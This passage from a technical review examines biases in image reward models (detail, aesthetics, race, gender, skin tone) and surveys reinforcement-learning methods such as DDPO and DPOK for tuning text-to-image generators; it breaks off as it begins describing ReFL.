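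A lower score for the detailed image is a bias only if people prefer that image, and the evidence that they do is weaker. Ba and colleagues assembled 360,000 sets of three images. Two images in each set came from Pick-a-Pic, where a user had preferred one to the other. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made the third from an enriched prompt, and the team assumed it was the best of the three and labelled it that way. Experts checked whether the prompts and images in 1,000 samples met the requirements, but not whether people preferred the third image.

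The team then trained two new scores on these sets. The ICT score (for "image-contained text") measures how much of the prompt an image covers. Its training target is CLIP's similarity divided by a threshold and capped at 1 for an ordinary image, and 1 for every detailed image, so further detail should not lower the score of an image that already covers the prompt. The HP score (for "high preference") is trained on the images alone, without the prompt, to rank detailed above preferred and preferred above rejected. Multiplying the two gives a combined score. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

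| Scorer | Preferred over rejected (users' choices) | Detailed over preferred (assumed label) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3 | 52.8 |
| ImageReward | 64.6 | 58.0 |
| HPSv2 | 67.0 | 71.6 |
| PickScore | 74.8 | 75.4 |
| ICT | 64.7 | 100 |
| HP | 65.0 | 100 |
| ICT × HP | 66.4 | 100 |

The perfect scores are suspect because a network could reach 100% just by recognising the look of the one generator that made every detailed image. PickScore beats the combined score by more than eight points in the only column that records human choices. The paper's headline gain of about ten points in average accuracy comes entirely from the assumed labels.

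Ba and colleagues' user study is better evidence. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo on each of their scores, and ten annotators compared the results on 300 prompts. Images from the generator tuned on HP won 70.9% of comparisons with images from the untuned one. Images from the generator tuned on the combined score won 71.4% against images from one tuned on PickScore. So people seem to like images that these scores rate highly, at least when they come from a recent generator. The study supports the direction of the bias but not its size, because the images differed in more than their amount of detail.

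PickScore's biases also seem to depend on the task. *Follow-Your-Preference++* examined inpainting, where a model fills in a missing part of a picture, and found that PickScore favoured dim light, muted colours and simple compositions with few details. In Ba and colleagues' experiment, tuning on PickScore added detail but distorted style and colour. Testing a reward model on one task may therefore reveal little about its biases on another.

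Some developers try to prevent bias while training the reward model. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained one on about five million votes from a public leaderboard, randomly changing the images' brightness, contrast and saturation and adding some noise. Because the label stays the same when these features change, they become less useful for predicting the winner. A drawback is that the reward model may also learn less about brightness when it matters, such as when the prompt asks for a dark room.

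### Images that are meant to be ugly

Users sometimes want a picture that most people would dislike, such as one with blur, harsh colours or a frightened face. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, tested how scorers rate images for such requests. They took 300 photo captions and had a language model add requests for two to four qualities that usually count as flaws. Various generators made one image from the plain caption and one from the altered prompt. Each scorer then rated both images against the altered prompt, and a large vision-language model, whose judgements agreed closely with people's, decided which image fitted that prompt better.

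BLIP picked the right image 96.5% of the time and CLIP 91.3%. Accuracy was lower after preference training, at 85.1% for PickScore, 76.2% for ImageReward, 56.5% for HPSv2.1 and 38.1% for HPSv3. HPSv3 was the most accurate scorer on all four sets of ordinary pairs in the previous section, but here it did worse than chance. ImageReward was trained from BLIP and scored 20 points lower, so a failure to understand the prompts is an unlikely explanation. The test has a weakness, because the right answer is usually the ugly image and a scorer that simply favoured ugly images would also do well.

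A narrower experiment used an image editor to make a happy person look angry, fearful or sad while changing as little else as possible. When the prompt named the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching face higher than the happy one in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. The corresponding figures were 55%, 49% and 77% for ImageReward, and 96%, 79% and 95% for BLIP.

Guo and colleagues also collected 2,928 real photographs with deliberate blur, grain or odd exposure, and generated a clean image of the same content for each. HPSv3 rated the clean images 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15, even though the prompts asked for the effects. This comparison is less controlled than the one with faces because the photographs and generated images also differ in many other ways.

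Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the scorers do what their makers intended, which is to find images that people generally like. About 89% of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40, and they had to agree with professional artists on 80% of test items before they could take part. HPSv3 may well reflect their taste accurately for ordinary prompts. The error appears when a user asks for an image that goes against general taste and the scorer still favours images that fit it, so an audit that uses only ordinary prompts will miss the error.

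### What gets through a quality filter

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, ran whole image collections through the LAION aesthetics predictor and examined which images rated highest, without editing or generating any. The predictor is a small network that rates an image from its CLIP embedding, without seeing a prompt. Its ratings were used to select training images for the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion, and 6.5 is a common threshold for high quality.

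The predictor scored 177 of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York at 6.5 or higher. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but nothing from the museum's African, Islamic or Egyptian collections. On WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western painting, 208 of 214 works by the cityscape painter Edouard Cortès passed, compared with one of 762 by Picasso and none of 4,968 abstract paintings. Taylor and colleagues also examined about 1.2 billion captioned web images that the predictor had rated at least 4.5. Images whose captions mentioned women passed the 6.5 threshold more often than expected by chance, and those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people passed less often.

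This kind of audit covers far more material than matched pairs can, but it can't isolate a cause. The predictor tends to give low ratings to photographs of three-dimensional objects, and several of the museum's non-Western departments contain many such objects. Some of the gap between cultures may therefore come from the predictor rating objects such as pots lower than paintings.

Taylor and colleagues traced where the ratings came from. About 60% of the training images came from an English-language photography contest site. Another 34% were AI images rated by 294 enthusiasts, the 50 most active of whom cast 87% of the votes. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining images. These raters probably just liked realistic photographs.

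One fault in the training data does fit the definition of bias. Voters on the contest site judged each photograph against others on the same theme, and photographs on themes such as fear received lower votes on average. The predictor was trained on these votes as if they were absolute ratings, so it could learn that frightening pictures are worse than cheerful ones, even though voters never compared the two.

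### Race and gender

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) carried out the most thorough audit of demographic bias in reward models so far. They used the models to score existing images that differ mainly in the person shown. They also used them to modify images, and recorded who appeared in the results.

The existing images come in counterfactual sets, which show the same portrait or scene with people of different apparent race or gender. CausalFace contains portraits, SocialCounterfactuals shows people in various occupations, and PAIRS covers a range of professions and settings. The match is imperfect, since earrings, facial hair or small parts of the background sometimes change along with the person. Abdel Magid and colleagues scored the images against prompts that named an occupation or a trait, such as "honest" or "threatening". For every scorer, dataset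 and prompt they then fitted a regression:

$$s=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{race}+\beta_2\,\text{gender}+\beta_3\,(\text{race}\times\text{gender})+\varepsilon$$

The scores s have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so a β₂ of 0.5 would mean that changing the person's apparent gender moves the score by half a standard deviation. The last coefficient, β₃, measures how much the effect of gender differs between races. If a scorer measured only quality and the sets were well matched, all three coefficients would be close to zero.

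Prompts about jobs produced the widest gender gaps, making up 27 of the top 30 on average across scorers. These gaps followed US employment statistics: male faces scored higher for jobs that mostly men do, and female faces for jobs that mostly women do. In many majority-female jobs, however, male faces still scored higher, while the reverse didn't happen in majority-male jobs. The gaps were smaller in SocialCounterfactuals, perhaps because a uniform or a workplace already shows what the person does.

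Abdel Magid and colleagues also ranked the images within each set. On average, HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, for flattering and unflattering prompts alike. VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to judge whether the image shows what the text describes, ranked White people high for positive prompts and low for negative ones. In terms of the earlier split of a score into general attractiveness a(x) and fit to the prompt m(x, c), the bias in HPSv2 and ImageReward looks like part of a, so better prompts would not help with it, while the bias in VQAScore looks like part of m.

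### Letting the scorer change the image

Score gaps matter more if they can change what a generator produces. To find out, Abdel Magid and colleagues used a method called ReNO on three one-step generators, which turn noise ε and a prompt c into an image in a single pass. ReNO leaves the generator G frozen and adjusts the noise so that the score r goes up. Each step replaces ε with

$$\varepsilon+\eta\,\nabla_{\varepsilon}\big[\lambda\,r(G(\varepsilon,c),c)+K(\varepsilon)\big]$$

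Here η is the step size, K keeps the noise close to the kind the generator was trained on, and λ sets the strength and direction of the push. The team took 100 steps per image.

One set of prompts asked for full-body photos of people doing ordinary things, such as eating a pizza or riding a bike. A classifier flagged sexual content in the images before and after the optimisation. Averaged over the generators, PickScore raised the rate of flagged images by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones. What counts as sexual content is open to dispute, but the team also used a separate segmentation model to measure how much of the visible person was bare skin. With PickScore, that share rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

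The test for race used prompts that named only a job and an activity, such as a doctor working at a hospital. For each of 120 combinations of race, gender and occupation, the researchers first searched for starting noise that made the generator show such a person. Then they ran ReNO and compared the apparent race before and after. With ImageReward and with HPSv2, more than 80% of the images of Black subjects ended up classified as White. Across all non-White groups, the share was 76.1% with ImageReward, 89.2% with HPSv2 and 36.2% with CLIP, while images of White people were nearly always still classified as White. With ImageReward, over 39% of the images of women also ended up classified as men.

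When the researchers reversed the test by setting λ to −1, which pushed the score down instead of up, non-White people kept their apparent race more often. With HPSv2 and ImageReward, more of the other images also turned into ones classified as Black. This is evidence against the objection that the starting noise was artificial and that any disturbance might have sent the image back to the generator's default, which is often a White person.

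The classifier is another possible weak point. It assigns race by comparing an image's CLIP embedding with average embeddings of photographs of people who reported their own race. HPSv2 is a version of CLIP and could share the classifier's mistakes. But ImageReward uses BLIP, and the results for ImageReward are nearly as strong.

The main limitation is that the optimisation changed the starting noise of one-step generators, not their weights. ReNO searches separately for each image, whereas fine-tuning makes one change to the weights that has to work for every prompt, typically in a many-step generator and sometimes with a KL penalty. The 80% figure therefore shows which way the scores push the images, but doesn't predict how many of the people depicted would change race after fine-tuning.

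The experiment also had no human raters, so it can't separate the scorers' own errors from what they learned from human ratings. Some of the bias may come from the ratings. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) found gender and ethnicity biases in human preference datasets, then looked for the same biases in the reward models trained on them. Its test images show, for instance, men and women of different ethnicities baking.

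### Changing only the lightness of the skin

Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, took a much narrower approach. (This is not the Xu who led the work on ImageReward.) A program identified the skin in each picture of a face and lightened or darkened it by 5, 10 or 15 points on a standard lightness scale, leaving all other pixels unchanged. Xu compared each edited picture with its original, so differences between people in pose, clothing and lighting did not affect the comparison. The faces were 210 real photographs and 54 synthetic portraits from the generator SDXL, and the prompt was always "a photo".

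Two numbers summarise how the score responds to changes in skin tone. The *asymmetry* is positive if lighter skin raises the score more than darker skin does, and negative if darker skin raises it more. The *fidelity index* is positive if the score falls when the skin is made either lighter or darker, so that the unedited picture scores highest. Xu also let each scorer choose the best of four candidates and measured how far the chosen skin tone differed from that of a random choice. The difference is given in degrees on a dermatological scale, where negative means darker. A star marks results that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

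| Scorer | Asymmetry, synthetic | Asymmetry, real | Shift from choosing, synthetic | Shift from choosing, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetics | −0.211\* | +0.032\* | −26.1°\* | +0.2° |
| PickScore | −0.051 | −0.008 | −5.2°\* | −3.2°\* |
| HPSv2 | −0.0027\* | +0.0022\* | −14.3°\* | +4.3°\* |
| ImageReward | +0.014 | +0.016 | −0.2° | −1.3° |

On synthetic faces, the LAION predictor appears to favour darker skin strongly. On real faces, the asymmetry reverses and is more than six times smaller, and the shift from choosing the best of four almost disappears. The remaining effect is mainly a penalty for any edit to the photograph, which Xu calls a fidelity preference. Testing only synthetic faces would therefore have suggested a large bias in the wrong direction for real people.

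Xu calls HPSv2's asymmetries negligible because they are small, but this is questionable because HPSv2's scores span a narrow range. When Ba and colleagues tuned a generator directly on HPSv2, its average score rose only from 0.277 to 0.282, and an asymmetry of 0.0027 is about half that increase. The 14-degree shift in the table also suggests that the effect is not trivial.

To check whether the penalty was specific to skin, Xu applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin. The LAION predictor's penalty for this edit was 0.81 times its penalty for the skin edit (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.19). For PickScore, the ratio was 1.22 (0.91 to 1.62). Both intervals are wide and include 1, so they give no evidence that these scorers treat skin differently from the rest of the image. The LAION predictor penalised blur about six times as heavily as a change in skin tone,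 while PickScore gave strongly blurred photographs higher scores than the originals.

The reason the synthetic faces give different results is less clear. Xu attributes the difference to how SDXL renders people with different skin tones. But each synthetic face was also compared only with versions of itself, which removes ordinary differences between portraits. Perhaps SDXL's faces are too bright or too smooth, and darkening them makes them look more like photographs. This is a guess, since the test used only 54 images from a single generator.

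### Why the two studies don't conflict

Xu tested the effect of skin lightness, whereas Abdel Magid and colleagues tested the effect of apparent race, so their results do not conflict. Apparent race also depends on face shape, hair texture and other features. If a Black man's skin is made 15 points lighter in a photograph, the lighting looks odd but he still looks Black. Abdel Magid and colleagues had considered using skin tone as a measure but rejected it because it depended heavily on lighting and left out features such as hair. A scorer can favour White faces even if lightness barely affects its scores. ImageReward seems to be an example, since it showed no significant asymmetry in Xu's test but strongly favoured White faces in the other.

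The prompts also differ. Xu's neutral prompt, "a photo", removes any link between the person and the text, whereas the widest gaps in the other study came from prompts about occupations. Xu says that the skin-lightness results neither confirm nor refute the findings about racial categories. The warning about synthetic images still applies to the counterfactual sets, which were synthetic too. Nobody has yet repeated those rankings on well-matched real photographs, which would be hard to obtain.

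### Running an audit

The following procedure combines the methods above. It is for a team that has already chosen a generator to tune and the kind of prompts to tune it for.

1. Pick an attribute and prepare matched images that differ in it and in as little else as possible. Score them with neutral prompts, with prompts that ask for the attribute and with prompts that ask for its opposite. Have people choose between the same images under the same prompts. With 1,000 independent choices the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a true even split can easily come out as 53 to 47.

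2. Do this once with real photographs and once with images from the generator to be tuned. If the results disagree, the purpose decides which to act on. For filtering a collection of photographs, the real images matter more. For tuning, the synthetic ones do, because those are what the scorer will see. A leaning that exists only on SDXL's faces would still push SDXL.

3. Add a placebo edit, such as the same change in lightness applied to the background, and compare its effect with that of the real edit. Some attributes fail at this point. Xu also tried to test for body size by stretching and narrowing torsos, and found that the scores followed the amount of distortion (a correlation of −0.40) and not the width of the body (0.004). No conclusion about body size was possible.

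4. Let the scorer choose the best of several candidates, and subtract the result of choosing at random. If three out of four candidates happen to have dark backgrounds, a random choice will usually have one too, and the scorer shouldn't get the blame. This step also shows whether a tiny difference in score is large enough to change which images win.

5. Correct for the number of comparisons. Xu's photographs covered seven population groups, which makes 21 possible pairs. The largest difference in the LAION predictor's asymmetry, between East Asian and Indian faces, looked significant on its own (p = 0.014). A test of all seven groups together gave p = 0.42.

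6. Run a short noise optimisation, upwards and downwards, with prompts that leave the attribute open. Look at the images as well as the classifier's counts, since this is the step most likely to turn up a change that nobody thought to test for.

7. Compare the scorer's gaps with the raters'. Where the score moves and people's choices don't, the scorer needs repair, for example by training it on further matched pairs that raters judged equal. Where both move together, retraining on the same ratings will only reproduce the preference. The team then has to decide whether it wants that preference in its generator, and if not, collect ratings from other people or with different instructions.

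## Optimising a reward on a small set of prompts

A reward model only assigns scores, so a separate training algorithm has to use those scores to update the generator's weights. The algorithms commonly associated with a small vocabulary date from 2023. Their developers trained mostly on short prompts built from templates, such as an animal's name or an animal doing something.

### Copying the better images

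Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, used the simplest approach. They combined 25 objects with colours, numbers and backgrounds to make about 2,700 prompts, such as "two blue dogs in the forest". Stable Diffusion 1.5 made 27,528 images for these prompts, and people marked each image as a good or bad match. After training a reward model on the marks, the team continued the generator's ordinary training on its own images, weighting each image by its reward:

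$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{own}}\big[-r(x,c)\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{orig}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\big]$$

The first average is over the generator's own images, and the second is over images like those it was originally trained on. The second term, weighted by λ, helps keep the generated images natural.

Nine people judged each comparison between the tuned generator and the original on 120 test prompts. In half of the comparisons, at least seven of the nine thought the tuned generator's images matched the prompt better, though image quality fell slightly. Sixty of the test prompts named objects that were supposedly absent from the rated images. But the paper's list of the 25 objects in those images includes tigers and wolves, which it elsewhere counts as unseen, so the results on these prompts are uncertain evidence of generalisation.

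This training is *off-policy*, meaning it uses images from an earlier version of the generator, here the untuned one. Black and colleagues call the approach reward-weighted regression and also tried it in several rounds, with new images in each. Their own method, DDPO, reached higher rewards on all three tasks. Generating new images more often helped reward-weighted regression only up to a point, and its rewards stayed below DDPO's.

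They attribute this to the term log p_θ(x | c), which ordinary diffusion training can only approximate through the ELBO. That explanation is probably incomplete, because the best method in Choi and colleagues' 2026 comparison also relied on the ELBO.

### How DDPO turns a score into an update

In DDPO, each of the T = 50 denoising steps is a decision: sampling the next image, x_{t−1}, given the prompt c and the current noisy image x_t. Each decision has a known Gaussian likelihood. The only reward is the score of the finished image.

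To raise the expected reward J, DDPO follows this gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;r(x_0,c)\Big]$$

Suppose the network predicts 0.50 for one number in the image, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, and the sampler draws 0.55. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the prediction is (0.55 − 0.50)/0.10², or 5. The update moves the prediction up towards 0.55 if the finished picture gets a positive reward, and down if the reward is negative. The same reward multiplies the derivative at all 50 steps, because nobody knows which steps made the picture good or bad.

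The method doesn't need the derivative of the reward, so it can use almost any numerical measure as the reward, including the size of a compressed file.

This gradient is valid only for images from the current generator, so each batch would allow only one update. To make four updates per batch of 256 images, Black and colleagues corrected for the small changes in between. They used the ratio of the new likelihood of each step to the old one:

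$$\rho_t=\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

With A for the normalised reward, the quantity to maximise becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\Big]$$

Raising ρ_t above 1 + ε brings no further gain for a good image, where A is positive, and neither does lowering it below 1 − ε for a bad one, where A is negative. Black and colleagues set ε to 0.0001, which is very small for reinforcement learning. In the example above, the ratio reaches the upper limit once the prediction rises by 0.00002. If all 50 steps reached it, the whole path from noise to image would become only 0.5% more likely. Many rounds can still add up to a large change, because each starts from the latest generator.

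The normalised reward compares an image with others for the same prompt:

$$A=\frac{r(x_0,c)-m_c}{s_c}$$

Here m_c and s_c are the running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for prompt c. Suppose pictures of ants average 5.0 on an aesthetic scale and pictures of butterflies average 6.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.3. An ant picture that scores 5.6 then has an A of +2, and a butterfly picture that scores 6.0 has an A of about −1.7. With a single average for all prompts, training would make the generator more likely to produce the poor butterfly picture and less likely to produce the good ant picture.

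### DPOK's penalty for moving away

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, developed a very similar algorithm at the same time and added a KL penalty. Since nobody can compute the exact penalty for finished images, they penalised the sum of the divergences at the individual steps, and proved that this sum is at least as large:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0\mid c)\big)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\big)\Big]$$

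Each term on the right compares two Gaussians with the same spread, so it equals the squared distance between the two predictions divided by 2σ_t². The sum can be much larger than the true divergence, because two generators may produce the same pictures through different intermediate steps.

Fan and colleagues gave the reward a weight of 10 and the penalty on divergence a weight of 0.01, so one extra point of reward could offset 1,000 units of divergence. Even this light penalty made a visible difference for the one prompt on which they tested it, "a green colored rabbit". Without the penalty, the tuned generator produced some oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes.

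For their main experiments, Fan and colleagues tuned a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for each of four prompts, with ImageReward as the reward. The prompts tested colour (the green rabbit), number (four wolves in a park), composition (a cat and a dog) and location (a dog on the moon). Each copy trained on 20,000 images that it had generated. Eight raters preferred the copies' images to those from a reward-weighted method with a similar penalty, both for matching the prompt and for image quality.

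Adding a second network that predicts the final reward from the current noisy image raised the average ImageReward score for the dog-on-the-moon prompt from 0.86 to 1.51. The second network makes the training updates less erratic.

Black and colleagues then trained a single generator on all four prompts with DDPO and no KL penalty. It scored higher than DPOK's separate generators on both ImageReward and the LAION aesthetics predictor, so DDPO didn't need a separate generator for each prompt. They also used a learning rate 30 times as high as DPOK's, so the result doesn't show that the penalty is useless. For the wolves, the LAION score began to fall within 25,000 images, a sign of overoptimisation.

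### The prompts they actually used

"Small vocabulary" covers several quite different sets of prompts:

| Work | Training prompts | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | about 2,700 combinations of object, colour, number and background | model trained on good/bad marks |
| Black and colleagues | 398 animal names | file size, small or large |
| Black and colleagues | 45 animal names | LAION aesthetics predictor |
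| Black and colleagues | the 45 animals with 3 activities | match between prompt and automatic caption |
| Black and colleagues | DPOK's 4 prompts, together | ImageReward |
| Fan and colleagues | 4 prompts, one generator each | ImageReward |
| Fan and colleagues | 104 photo captions, together | ImageReward |
| Fan and colleagues | 183 prompts from DrawBench, together | ImageReward |

In their DDPO experiments, Black and colleagues used a reward unrelated to human taste for their largest set of prompts, and used ImageReward on only four prompts. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well ImageReward works as a reward across many prompts.

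The last two rows show that DPOK can also train one generator on many prompts at once. Training on the 183 prompts of DrawBench, a test set meant to be difficult for image generators, raised the average ImageReward score from 0.13 to 0.58. Training on the photo captions raised it from 0.22 to 0.55. The aesthetic scores also rose slightly. Each run used 50,000 images, or about 270 per DrawBench prompt and 480 per caption, compared with 20,000 in each single-prompt run. Fan and colleagues measured these gains on the training prompts, so the results don't show whether the generator also improves on new ones.

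### What carried over to new prompts

Black and colleagues tested new prompts on the generator they had tuned for aesthetics on 45 animals. They tracked its average LAION score on 38 other animals and 50 everyday objects, such as a toaster and a coffee cup. The gain carried over very well to the new animals and less well to the objects.

This contradicts the strongest version of the small-vocabulary claim, that such tuning affects only the training prompts. But aesthetics is an easy case for generalisation, because the LAION predictor doesn't see the prompt. The tuning had turned realistic pictures into artistic drawings, and a generator that draws everything in that style will score higher on toasters too, even if it has learned nothing about following prompts.

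The generator tuned on animals and activities is a better test. Its three activities were riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. The reward measured how closely a vision-language model's description of each picture matched the prompt. After tuning, the generator could draw a capybara washing dishes and a duck taking an exam, although neither capybaras nor exams had appeared during tuning. For the new activities, though, Black and colleagues show sample pictures but report no success rate. Nearly all the images also became more cartoon-like. The vision-language model may recognise cartoons more easily, and animals doing human things may usually be drawn as cartoons.

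Training on a wider set of prompts may help the generator learn difficult ones, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", which it never managed before tuning. Black and colleagues argue that training on this prompt alone would probably have failed, because there would have been no successes to reward, and that the generator must have learned from other animals on bikes. This is plausible, but partly correct pictures also earn some reward, so training on the dolphin prompt alone might have worked. They did not test this.

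In *Towards Better Alignment*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained DDPO on three templates, each with its own short list of prompts: animals with activities, fruit and vegetables in given colours, and pairs of objects in given positions. The reward was CLIP's similarity between image and prompt. They compared DDPO with their own variant, B²-DiffuRL, which trains the last denoising steps first and gradually adds the earlier ones. It also compares images that branch off from the same partly denoised image, so that any difference in reward must come from the steps after the branch. The table gives the average CLIP score on new prompts from the same templates.

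| Template | Untuned | DDPO | B²-DiffuRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and activity | 0.3515 | 0.3698 | 0.3748 |
| Colour and fruit or vegetable | 0.3168 | 0.3175 | 0.3252 |
| Two objects and their position | 0.2977 | 0.3134 | 0.3183 |

DDPO's gain carried over for two of the templates but almost vanished for colours. B²-DiffuRL used the same 40 colour prompts and gained twelve times as much, so the narrow set can't be the whole reason for DDPO's poor result there. However, the differences are small, and the table gives no margins of error. CLIP supplied both the reward and the evaluation scores, so the scores could rise without people seeing a better match between image and prompt.

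The tuning made the images less varied. In Hu and colleagues' samples, every picture that DDPO made for the animal template looked like a cartoon, and backgrounds for the other two templates tended towards a single colour. A standard measure of diversity fell for all three templates.

All of these tests were limited to new prompts as short and simple as the training prompts, and to Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was already old when Hu and colleagues used it. A duck taking an exam, for example, is a new subject but still an animal doing an activity. The results don't show what happens with a 40-word prompt that names a style, a camera angle and four objects.

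Later tests have kept some of this narrowness. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) and *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024) both use DPOK's four training prompts as examples of unseen prompts.

### Narrow data, a limited method or an unreliable reward

Black and colleagues did train DDPO on small sets of prompts, but the small-vocabulary claim also suggests a possible fault in the algorithm and another in the reward. They describe the limited variety of their prompts as something for future work to expand, not as the result of a failure with larger sets.

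Lee and Ye (2025), in *PCPO*, give a different reason for the small prompt sets. They write that training instability limited the early methods to "constrained vocabularies", and cite the DDPO and DPOK papers. Neither paper reports trying a wide set of prompts and failing. The closest support is Fan and colleagues' remark in the DPOK paper that training on many prompts takes longer and needs more tuning and engineering.

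Some experiments used wider sets, such as Fan and colleagues' 183 prompts. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) describes DDPO experiments that used 300 detailed descriptions of animals, vehicles, furniture and landscapes as prompts, with ImageReward among the rewards. *DiffExp* (2025) trained on DrawBench with a method that explores more varied images, and it reached higher rewards than its baseline on 150 difficult prompts outside the training set.

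DDPO failed when researchers tried it on 100,000 prompts. In *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) cite earlier experiments and link DDPO's instability at large scale to its lack of a KL penalty. They add that penalising the whole denoising path, as DPOK does, has given weaker results.

DDPO normalises rewards using a running average for each prompt, which may be another reason. A run of 50,000 images gives each of 45 prompts about 1,100 images, or each of 398 prompts about 126. With 100,000 prompts, most would never come up and the rest would rarely come up twice, so the running averages would be meaningless. This problem is specific to DDPO's way of normalising rewards. Lee and Ye describe a newer reward-based method, GRPO, that makes several images for the same prompt in each round and compares them with one another, so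 it needs no history for any prompt.

A better algorithm can't solve the separate problem of an unreliable reward. If the scorer misjudges images for a certain kind of prompt, training on more of those prompts will teach the generator more of the scorer's mistakes. DDPO's experiments with file size can't reveal this problem, because file size is measured correctly whatever the prompt.

Fan and colleagues checked ImageReward's preference accuracy on several kinds of prompt. It chose the right image in 86.1% of pairs for colour, 79.7% for both location and composition, and 73.7% for number. Its accuracy was lower, at 65.1%, on the longer prompts from users in its own test set.

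These figures more likely reflect disagreement among people than a failure of ImageReward on open vocabulary. The long prompts come from the same source as its training data, while Fan and colleagues created the simple prompts separately. People easily agree on whether a rabbit is green, but often disagree about which of two elaborate fantasy portraits is better. Short prompts therefore give the algorithm a cleaner reward, which is a good reason to start with them, but success on them may overstate what the same algorithm would achieve on users' own prompts.

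Measuring the training reward on new prompts can't reveal a faulty scorer either, because the same scorer is used for both training and evaluation. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* partly avoids this problem by tuning generators on the LAION predictor and evaluating them with other rewards, on eight new animals such as a snail and an octopus. The paper's own two methods did better than DDPO on this test, which suggests that some of the loss comes from how DDPO optimises the reward, not only from the reward itself.

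### The "Four roses" case

In one of Fan and colleagues' experiments, ImageReward corrected a bias, although it is usually described as a source of bias. Given the prompt "Four roses", Stable Diffusion tended to produce whiskey-related images, presumably because Four Roses is a brand of whiskey and many of the generator's training images from the web carried the brand's name. ImageReward gave those images low scores. After Fan and colleagues tuned the generator on this prompt, it produced images of the flowers, and its average score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

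The correction was possible because the generator had learned which pictures appear beside the words on the web, while ImageReward had also learned from people who compared pictures with prompts. Optimising ImageReward's scores can remove an error where those people's judgement is better than the web data, but it can also add one where the scorer has learned a bias of its own. In Abdel Magid and colleagues' noise experiments, for example, optimising ImageReward's scores turned most of the Black subjects into people whom a classifier labelled White.

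The case also covers only one phrase, with a generator tuned on that phrase alone, and the reported score comes from the same scorer that guided the tuning. Fan and colleagues reasonably assumed that most users who type "Four roses" want flowers, but a user who wanted the whiskey would now get a worse picture. They did not test whether the correction carried over to other brand names with an everyday meaning.

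## Optimising a reward on open-ended prompts

DDPO compares each image's reward with a running average for its prompt, so it has to sample every prompt often. Black and colleagues generated 256 images per round. With 45 prompts, each prompt gets about 5.7 images per round, and with 398 prompts each gets 0.64. With 100,000 prompts, each prompt comes up about once in 390 rounds. At four updates per round, the generator is updated about 1,560 times before a prompt recurs, so the stored average would be based on images that the generator no longer makes.

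### Why DDPO failed on 100,000 prompts

*PRDP* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) ran DDPO on more than 100,000 prompts from HPSv2's training data. The run used 512 prompts per round for 1,000 rounds, so each prompt came up about five times in total. DDPO normally subtracts a prompt's own average reward from each of its rewards, but when it has too few rewards for that prompt, it subtracts the average over the whole round. It nearly always used the round's average in this run, and the tuned generator produced irrelevant pictures and sometimes meaningless noise.

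To see what the shared average does, split an image's reward r into the average for its prompt, m_c, and the image's own deviation, d. Subtracting m_c leaves only d. Subtracting the average over all prompts, m̄, leaves

$$r-\bar m=d+(m_c-\bar m)$$

The extra term is the same for every image of a prompt. In the earlier example, it would favour poor butterfly pictures over good ant pictures. Its effect cancels over many images of the same prompt, because a generator can't make all its images more likely at once, but with one image per prompt it remains as noise. Suppose the standard deviation of average rewards between prompts is three times that of rewards within a prompt. The variance of the training signal is then 1 + 3² = 10 times as large as it would be without the extra term, and an equally precise update takes roughly ten times as many images.

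Deng and colleagues tested this explanation on the 45 animal prompts, where DDPO normally works. Without per-prompt averages, DDPO became unstable there too. Neither version had a KL penalty, so the lack of one can't explain the difference between them. Anil and colleagues blame that lack for DDPO's failure at scale, and it may still have made the failure on 100,000 prompts worse.

Later methods do not use stored averages. Some use the gradient of the reward to improve an image without comparing it with other images. Others generate several images for the same prompt at once and compare them.

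### Using the slope of the reward

Most reward models are neural networks, so a program can calculate the gradient of the reward, which is how the score would change if each number in the image changed slightly. It then passes the gradient back through the sampler to the generator's weights, which is called backpropagation. Adding a constant to all rewards for one prompt leaves the gradient unchanged, so the method doesn't need to subtract the prompt's average reward.

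Backpropagation through 40 or 50 denoising steps takes a great deal of memory. Xu and colleagues avoided most of it with ReFL (reward feedback learning), which they published together with ImageReward. One round works like this:

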